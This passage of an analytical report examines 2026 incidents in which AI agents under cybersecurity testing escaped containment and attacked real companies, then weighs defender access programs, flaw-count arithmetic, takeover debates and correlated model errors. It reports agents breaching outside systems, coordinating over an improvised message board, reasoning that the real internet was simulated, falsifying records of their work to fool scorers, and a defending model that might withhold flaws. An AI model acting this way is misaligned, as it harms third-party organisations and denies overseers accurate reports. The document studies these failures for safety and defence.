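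OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training used the package service to leave each other notes and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around that time. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced it to the agents' improvised message board and advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

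OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the June alert did reach people, and they let the test continue. The bigger problem in May and June was that OpenAI didn't recognize what it had detected.

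### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It found three, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

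All four incidents happened in exercises built by the security company Irregular. Claude was incorrectly told that it had no internet access, and the instructions set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
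| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that the internet was simulated |
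| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Assumed a simulation for most of the run, then concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The attacks in the July report used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Hugging Face is a technology company with an AI system monitoring its alerts, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary organization would detect an attack by a model.

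In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had apparently believed its instructions. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, mainly because of what it had learned about Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but had little effect on its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

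Anthropic now describes the fault as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic does not claim that Mythos 5 knew the truth, but under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of knowing, this would still be misalignment and not an honest mistake. The case of Opus 4.7 is less clear, because it knew the company was real but thought it had permission. It attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission.

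The research model, the newest of the three in the July report, stopped attacking by itself, but this was partly luck. When the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic had at first taken some comfort from the model's stopping.

How often models behave this way depends heavily on the situation. The three incidents in the July report came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic had searched. But in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company.

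Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration.

### Meta and Google

On August 5 Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access, according to Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Its first statement didn't name the victim and was short and vague, as Huo (2026) pointed out in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Willison (2026) notes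 that Google has confirmed a similar case, in which Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access open in the Meta and Anthropic cases, while OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. This makes the OpenAI case stronger evidence of what models can do against working defenses.

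Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so the three containment failures are not independent. The cases are better evidence about the models, because the three developers trained them separately and models from all three attacked real companies once they could reach them. For Meta and Google, however, too little detail is public to tell whether the models had good reason to think the targets were part of the exercise.

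### Were these models misaligned attackers?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face count as misaligned because of the means they used. OpenAI wanted them to do well on ExploitGym, but not by breaking into another company, and the agents often recognized this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

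Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent identified the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another continued the attack but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset through a compromised account, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a person. Such cases were rare. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

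The agents were trying to pass a test, or to help other agents pass it. Of the 100 whose motives Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, but as far as anyone has found, this was only to cheat on the test. Anthropic likewise found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercises, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

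Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that OpenAI's agents intended to deceive people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious files. But the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones the investigators saw were small trials. The agents' stated reason was always to fool the automated scorer, but the techniques they were developing would also work on people who relied on those records.

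### A failure of containment or a new kind of attacker

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos considers the OpenAI case more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. McKerchar thinks the same is true of Anthropic's incidents. Much of the damage began with exposed credentials, weak passwords or an internet connection that should have been closed, which strongly supports this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

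Better containment would have kept the models from reaching their targets, but it would not have changed what they tried to do. OpenAI did have containment in place, and its agents got through it by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and it expects human attackers to start using such groups deliberately.

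OpenAI is more reassuring about alignment, calling the incident an outlier produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings make this only partly convincing. In training runs that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of systems outside the task became more common over time. Some of this behavior had earned rewards, which reinforced it. OpenAI also acknowledges that every current frontier model sometimes cheats on its tasks in some form. At least two parts of this unusual combination, impossible tasks and a learned habit of looking for ways around them, were not unusual in themselves.

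A better reason for caution about generalizing is that people had told these models to hack something, with safeguards off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Both results are somewhat reassuring for a company worried about the AI agents it already uses.

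These incidents are less reassuring about unreleased models. Developers run these tests before release, so a new frontier model may have the fewest restrictions when its developer knows the least about it and outside defenders have no access to it. In July 2026, the developer was also relying on isolation that its models could escape.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, worries that outside the laboratory, personal AI agents that can reach each other through email, chat and shared documents would have everything needed for a worm, which is malicious software that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. Nobody has reported such a worm arising from ordinary use. But the Hugging Face case offers some support for the mechanism, because more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined the attack once it was under way, most of them very quickly.

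### What the outside investigators could not check

Most of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and about $400,000 in computing credits, and they took no payment.

The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning during the incident. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. The agreement did not cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects.

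The investigators couldn't run experiments on the research model either, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the model. That context would have helped explain the model's behavior. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

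Their biggest difficulty was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. They didn't catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans rests largely on this model's scans, which they say could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI's own search for serious deception had found nothing notable but was still under way.

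METR's inquiry into the Anthropic incidents has broader terms than the one Wijk and colleagues conducted at OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The inquiry could therefore examine whether such behavior is part of a pattern, a question Wijk and colleagues had to leave open.

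## When defenders do not have the strongest model

Premise 2 of the case for defense is that defenders search for flaws before attackers do, with tools at least as good. AI developers can help make this true by giving defenders a new model before the public gets it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did in 2026. This policy makes sense against human misusers, but it comes too late against an unreleased model that attacks on its own, because the model has its abilities before its developer can share them with anyone.

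### How early and restricted access works

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing, gave some defenders a head start of about two months. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the program began with about 50 organizations, and that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the time it expanded. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company restricted access because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse.

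On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. Organizations that joined Glasswing in June had at most a little more than a week's lead over the public. Their lead over criminals is longer, because Fable refuses much of what a criminal would ask for, but it lasts only until criminals get past those refusals or find an equally good model without them.

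Approved defenders can also get the same abilities as everyone else with fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models block most cyber work, and offers security professionals three tiers of wider access. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, cover Claude Mythos 5.2:

- Defense Access is for work such as investigating an intrusion or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government ID, including people who maintain open-source software. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
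- Red Team Access is for authorized break-in tests and writing exploits. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 people each, and they must run background checks and prove that they already do this work. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target.

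OpenAI's program, Daybreak, works in much the same way. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without the usual filters, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a selected group of Daybreak Red customers on November 5, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026). By default, those customers can reach it only from OpenAI-approved networks.

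Google gave defenders a head start similar to Glasswing's. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google offered Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders through its Fairwind Program. Zorz (2026) adds in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that they got the model without its cyber safeguards, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait.

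Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that these programs found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, counting only some of the organizations with early access. At Booz Allen, a consulting firm, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures do not show how many of the flaws were fixed.

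The programs also exclude some defenders. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that companies with compliance budgets can audit their systems first, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software in those systems remain exposed. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber but less fair for the lower tiers, which accept individuals.

Even defenders who gain access to a strong model can lose it. In June 2026, Anthropic needed the US government's permission to restore Mythos to selected organizations, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026).

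### Why the order reverses for an unreleased model

A developer normally trains a model, tests it internally, shares it with approved defenders and then releases it to the public. Most criminals have to wait for the public release, which gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. But a misaligned model can act as soon as its developer starts running it, so an early access program can't give outside defenders a head start over it.

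For at least three weeks in 2026, OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, than the one it was offering defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI had just delayed Astra because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. Critical is the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's risk framework, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model OpenAI gave defenders that day, was one level lower, at High. Astra launched in September.

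Delaying Astra was a reasonable precaution against misusers, but it also prolonged the period when only OpenAI's own systems were exposed to the model. A delay helps against a misaligned model only if the developer uses it for testing and containment, or stops running the model. The same applies to the 30-day pre-release review that the White House called for in June. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), supports that review and recommends that it also look for misaligned behavior, such as a model copying itself to other servers.

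Some models never reach outside defenders, even through early access programs. In August, OpenAI stated that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. No early access program would therefore have given outside defenders the research model that ran most of the attacking agents.

The developer is the only defender that has a new model from the start. After training GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI used it to search widely used software for flaws. The model found two in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser that an attacker could combine to escape one of its protective layers, and more than 400 in a popular operating system kernel. If developers did this with each new model before giving it risky internal work, they could fix some of the flaws it might otherwise exploit. They couldn't do much for private systems like Hugging Face's, whose code they don't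 normally see. They would also be relying on a model they hadn't finished testing to report what it found.

### The count of flaws when one side is more skilled

The earlier formula for attacker-only flaws, N × a × (1 − d), also works when the attacker's chance of finding a flaw, a, differs from the defender's, d. With 100 flaws, and defenders who fix everything they find in time, it gives these results:

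| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Attacker-only flaws if the searches are independent | Attacker-only flaws if the searches overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | about 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 90% | about 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 50% | about 50 | 49 |
| 90% | 99% | about 1 | 0 |

Finding many of the same flaws as attackers favors defenders when both sides are equally skilled, but this overlap barely helps a weaker defender. If an attacker finds 99 flaws and a defender finds 90, the attacker has at least nine that the defender missed, however similar their methods.

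However, extra skill helps an attacker little if the defender already finds most flaws. If a defender finds 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker who improves from finding 90% of flaws to 99% gains about one more, and even a perfect attacker gets only the ten that the defender missed. The number of missed flaws depends on the defender's own skill, so defenders most need a model that misses very little, whether or not a better one exists elsewhere.

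This holds only while N stays at 100, and the PHP case showed that N can grow with the attacker's skill. Suppose a stronger model can exploit 40 more bugs that the defender's model doesn't recognize as dangerous. The attacker finds nearly all of them, so the defender at 90% now faces about 50 attacker-only bugs instead of 10.

Slow patching can leave a defender worse off than a weaker model would. The earlier defender found 99% of the flaws but closed only half of those in time, which left about 50 open. A defender who finds 90% and closes all of them would have about 10 left.

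### A head start measured in months

Timing can be worked out in a similar way. Suppose that a new generation of models makes a certain flaw findable, and that each side finds it on the day it gets such a model. The period of exposure is then

months by which the defender gets the model after the attacker + months the defender needs to patch

A defender who is three months behind the attacker and needs one month to patch is exposed for four months. A defender who is two months ahead and needs one month to patch is never exposed, because the patch is in place a month before the attacker can find the flaw. But if the second defender needs six months to patch, the exposure is again four months, despite the head start.

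A developer can give defenders a model before human misusers get it by choosing who has access. But if the attacker is the developer's own unreleased model, outside defenders can have an equally strong model first only if another developer has already built one and shared it. Suppose approved defenders get a new model two months after its developer starts running it and two months before any criminal does, and they need one month to patch. They are still exposed to the model itself for three months.

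The calculation does not include the time an attacker needs to turn a flaw into a break-in. This delay may give defenders several more weeks against human criminals, but it would give them almost no extra time against agents as fast as those in the Hugging Face attack.

### How far apart the models are

A defender may lack the strongest model because it has not been released, because the defender can only use open-weight models, or because safeguards stop the defender's model from helping. These gaps differ in size and need different remedies.

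An unreleased model can be much more capable than a public one that is only a few months older. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same supporting software, built working exploits for 166. The public could already use Sol in early July, about four months before GPT-6 Cyber came out. An organization that used Sol to decide which Linux bugs were urgent might have put off fixing hundreds that the newer model could exploit.

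Other tests show smaller differences. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Part of the gap on Linux may therefore come from specialized training, which both Cyber models had and Sol did not.

The original ExploitGym results, from May 2026, also compare models from different developers. Out of 898 tasks, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and software solved fewer than 15 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The two rival companies' leading models were fairly close to each other and far ahead of most others. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, and often gave up early because it judged that nobody could exploit the target.

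The gap between closed and open-weight models is harder to estimate. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with the cyber abilities that American models showed in spring 2026 or will have them in slightly less than a year. That range is wide, and it is a forecast about Chinese developers rather than a measured lag for models that anyone can download. Developers can keep a model private for months before publishing its parameters, or never publish them.

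The gap between closed and open-weight models protects defenders who have a closed model when a criminal has only open-weight ones, but it hurts defenders when the attacker is a closed model and the defenders have only an open-weight one, as Hugging Face did when it fell back on GLM-5.2. If open-weight models really trail by eleven months, a defender who relies on them and takes a month to patch is exposed for a year.

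### Safeguards that block defenders

A defender may also have a model that is capable enough but refuses to do the work. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal filters and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, which removes those filters, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol had also learned in training to refuse these requests.

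Daybreak Blue still has uses. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without triggering a permission prompt, which would be as useful to a thief as to a tester. Most defenders spend less time on tools like this than on reading logs, reviewing code and checking patches, which is the kind of work Daybreak Blue is for.

Shortly after the Hugging Face disclosure, Diana Kelley of Noma Security complained that no frontier provider offered people investigating an intrusion a verified way around the safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports her advice to keep a vetted, self-hosted model as a backup. The tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced largely address her complaint. But even a two-day review is too slow for someone whose network is already under attack, so defenders need approval in advance. Anthropic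 also warns that approved users may still be refused. Kelley's advice therefore remains sound, although a defender who switches to a self-hosted model in an emergency will usually be switching to a weaker one.

The models that attacked Hugging Face ran with weakened safeguards, so giving every defender the same models with the usual safeguards would not have made the two sides equal.

### Buterin, Kokotajlo and Davidson on a six-month lead

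A year before these incidents, people already disagreed about how much a lead matters. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, within a few years. In one version, the leading American company wrongly believes its AI is aligned, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

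Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He accepted the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument and asked what would happen if both sides benefited from it.

Buterin expects cybersecurity to strongly favor defense in the end. If good tools for finding bugs and verifying code are openly available, developers can run them on every change and remove the bugs before release. He expects some flaws to survive, because human intentions are hard to specify and people will accept lower standards where security matters little. But he thinks systems that people's lives depend on can be made secure. He concedes that an attacker with exclusive use of a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs in the short term.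 He thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up.

Buterin's main evidence in 2025 was a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI tool. That is weak support for such a large claim. Riley reports better evidence from later tests, in which neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. However, several of the 2026 break-ins relied on exposed credentials or weak passwords, which a search of the code before release would often miss.

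He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes. But that follows only if the copies try to write secure code, and in the scenario they are on the attacker's side.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with an aligned AI could prepare defenses against any particular plan of attack, but he doubts that such a rival would exist in time. He thinks AI would be improving so quickly that a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome, because the stronger AI might think of a plan that the defenders hadn't, or undermine their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company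 back more than three months, so a company already three months behind would end up more than six months behind.

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of rapid AI progress, replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. He sees this as a reason to be more hopeful about a world where only one company solves alignment, and to oppose merging all the companies' efforts into a single project.

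Each position depends on assumptions about speed and rivals:

| | Speed | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Defensive technology improves quickly too, and people deploy it in time | Someone stays close enough to the leader, and good defensive tools spread widely |
| Kokotajlo | AI improves so fast that six months is a very large difference in ability | Companies merge or fall behind, and those that take the trouble to align their models trail |
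| Davidson | An AI needs years of physical construction before it can take over | At least one developer with an aligned AI remains independent |

Davidson's argument is much weaker for cyberattacks than for a takeover. Breaking into a network needs no factories, and an attacker with a six-month lead could get into many systems before defenders caught up. But the years it takes to build factories may well affect whether the attacker could turn that access into lasting control.

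The recent figures give Kokotajlo some support on speed. If four months can make more than a fivefold difference in working Linux exploits, six months is a long time even without the explosive progress that *AI 2027* describes. But the hardened targets held out against both of OpenAI's strongest models, so such differences may not always be decisive.

So far, the evidence on rivals is more encouraging than Kokotajlo feared. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave defenders access to very capable models in the autumn of 2026. An OpenAI test also provides slight evidence against the assumption that better-behaved models must be less capable. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs when it had no safety instructions, and the more capable GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. Staying within bounds on a test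 is much easier than aligning a superintelligent AI, so we can infer little from this result about how long the harder task would take.

Rival AIs might also fail to check each other. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden worried that several misaligned superintelligences would cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would instead make a deal with people and report the others. Finnveden agreed that such deals were worth trying but doubted people would offer enough. If he is right, having several developers near the frontier protects defenders only when at least one of their AIs is on the defenders' side.

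### Does spreading capable models help defense?

Buterin concludes that hostility to open-weight models is becoming riskier, because spreading the technology helps keep any one actor from getting too far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees, despite their other differences. Willison similarly concludes from the Hugging Face case that restrictions on American models may be making people less safe, since Chinese open-weight models appear to have none.

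Making a model widely available can also help criminals, and CSIS notes that users can easily remove an open-weight model's restrictions. Demand for unrestricted models is high. According to SecureWorld, the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face advertised as free of safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection, though, and many of those users presumably have no interest in hacking. People also don't always build useful defensive tools when they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked in the 2025 discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

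Who gains from a wider release depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. A public model finds 50% of them, a restricted model finds 90%, and an unreleased model finds 99%. These percentages are invented, and the searches are assumed to be independent. The table shows how many flaws only the attacker finds, before and after the developer releases the restricted model to everyone without safeguards.

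| Defender | Attacker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the restricted model and fixes everything it finds | Human misuser | 5 | 9 |
| Already has the restricted model and fixes everything it finds | Unreleased model | 10 | 10 |
| Has only the public model and fixes everything it finds | Human misuser | 25 | 9 |
| Has only the public model and fixes everything it finds | Unreleased model | 50 | 10 |
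| Fixes nothing | Human misuser | 50 | 90 |
| Fixes nothing | Unreleased model | 99 | 99 |

When the attackers are criminals, the wider release greatly helps a competent defender who had no access before and slightly hurts one who already had it. It is worst for organizations that don't patch, because criminals can now find nearly twice as many of their flaws. When the attacker is the unreleased model, the release makes no defender worse off and greatly helps the one who had no access. Someone mainly worried about criminals and neglected systems can therefore reasonably oppose a release that someone mainly worried about a misaligned frontier model would support.

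The table assumes that defenders have had time to search for vulnerabilities and patch them. In the first weeks after a release, criminals have the new model and most defenders haven't finished searching and patching with it, which is a good reason to give defenders early access. But while the developer delays wider release, defenders without early access must use a weaker model to defend against any unreleased one.

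## When attacker and defender use the same model family

Giving every defender the attacker's model would close the capability gap. It would also make the case for defense depend more on premise 3, that the defenders' tools report and fix what they find. If a criminal and a bank both use Claude, each copy follows its user's instructions. But if the attacker is a misaligned model, the bank's tool may have acquired the same aims in their shared training.

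### Shared skill, shared weaknesses and shared aims

Using the same model as the attacker has three separate effects, and one of them helps the defender.

Shared skill helps the defender. If both sides can find the same flaws, the defender can fix them before the attacker finds them. Calif and Google's Wiz team both found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. Once people had installed the patches, a criminal with the same model could not use those flaws against them.

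Shared weaknesses usually hurt the defender, though less in searching for flaws than in judging evidence. If both sides overlook a flaw, that attacker can't use it, but someone with a different model may. When a defender's model decides whether a strange log entry is a sign of an attack or whether a patch works, it may make the same mistake as the model whose work it is checking. For example, a second copy of Claude Mythos 5 might have accepted the first one's reasoning that the real internet was simulated. But copies that hadn't been through the run judged single pieces of the evidence better. A fresh copy doesn't share the weaknesses that come from what another copy has just been doing.

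Shared goals harm the defense most, because a defending model that has the same goals as the attacker may leave a flaw out of its report, write a patch that doesn't quite work, or help the attacker directly.

When GPT-5.6 Sol read the Hugging Face transcripts for Wijk and colleagues, it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. It may have misread the situation in the same way the agents did, or it may have begun to share their aim. These effects can be hard to tell apart because the summaries would look much the same in either case.

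### What withholding does to the count

The earlier formula needs only one addition. Let w be the share of its findings that the defender's model withholds. If the two searches are independent and defenders promptly fix everything the model reports, the expected number of attacker-only flaws is

N × a × (1 − d × (1 − w))

If the two sides are equally skilled and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker is left with only what the defender's model withholds:

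N × a × w

For a system with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Each side finds | Defender's model withholds | Attacker-only flaws, independent searches | Attacker-only flaws, identical searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nothing | 25 | 0 |
| 50% | 5% of its findings | about 26 | 2.5 |
| 99% | nothing | about 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% of its findings | about 2 | about 1 |
| 99% | 5% of its findings | about 6 | about 5 |

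If the two sides search independently and each finds half of the flaws, withholding 5% of flaws from the defender hardly matters, because the defender already misses half. If each finds 99%, the same withholding makes the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about six times as large. It also raises the attacker's chance of holding at least one usable flaw from 63% to more than 99%. Premise 3 therefore matters more as the models get better.

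Greater skill at finding flaws doesn't solve the problem, because a defender's model that found every flaw but withheld 5% of them would still leave that 5% unpatched. Slow patching can leave just as many flaws open, but the owner at least knows about them and can watch the machine or disconnect it.

The 5% figure is invented, and the table assumes that the model withholds flaws at random. A model acting to help an attacker would presumably withhold the flaws most useful to the attacker, so a much smaller percentage could do as much damage.

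### How far different models' mistakes overlap

As a precaution, defenders can use a tool from a different developer. This helps with shared weaknesses only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the gap is large.

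After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the smaller dataset, and 7 points more often in the larger one. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

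Those models are now old, but in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. They counted how often each of the 703 pairs gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the agreement expected from the models' error rates and from how often the other models chose each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the most agreement possible.

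They also used a compression program to measure how alike the models' writing was. If the program can shrink two texts much further together than separately, the texts share patterns. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 on the scale of shared mistakes. The pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086, so they still had about half as much excess overlap. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference. Writing style is only modestly linked to shared mistakes, so comparing it is a rough way to choose a second security tool.

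Confidence doesn't identify the shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens in general.

None of these studies measured whether models miss the same software flaws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests why the results may be better for flaws than for quiz questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. At least one of the other 14 models correctly answered about five-sixths of the questions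 the best one missed, although with 14 extra attempts some of those answers may have been luck.

Nothing in a legal quiz shows which model is right, so the 98.4% is out of reach in practice. Such a score may be achievable when searching for software flaws, because a defender can test each report, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. It is then enough for one model to find the flaw, even if the other 14 miss it. Deciding whether odd activity in a log is an attack, or whether a bug is harmless, is more like the quiz, and a committee of similar models may agree on the wrong answer.

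A second model that only reviews the first model's reports is less useful than one that searches for flaws itself. Kim and colleagues had models grade each other's answers. The graders overrated weaker models, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves, and in some cases they especially overrated models from their own company. They underrated stronger models, because they couldn't recognize right answers to questions they had got wrong. A weaker model reviewing a stronger model's bug reports would probably reject some real flaws, and it would never see the ones the stronger model had withheld.

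### Do traits pass between related models?

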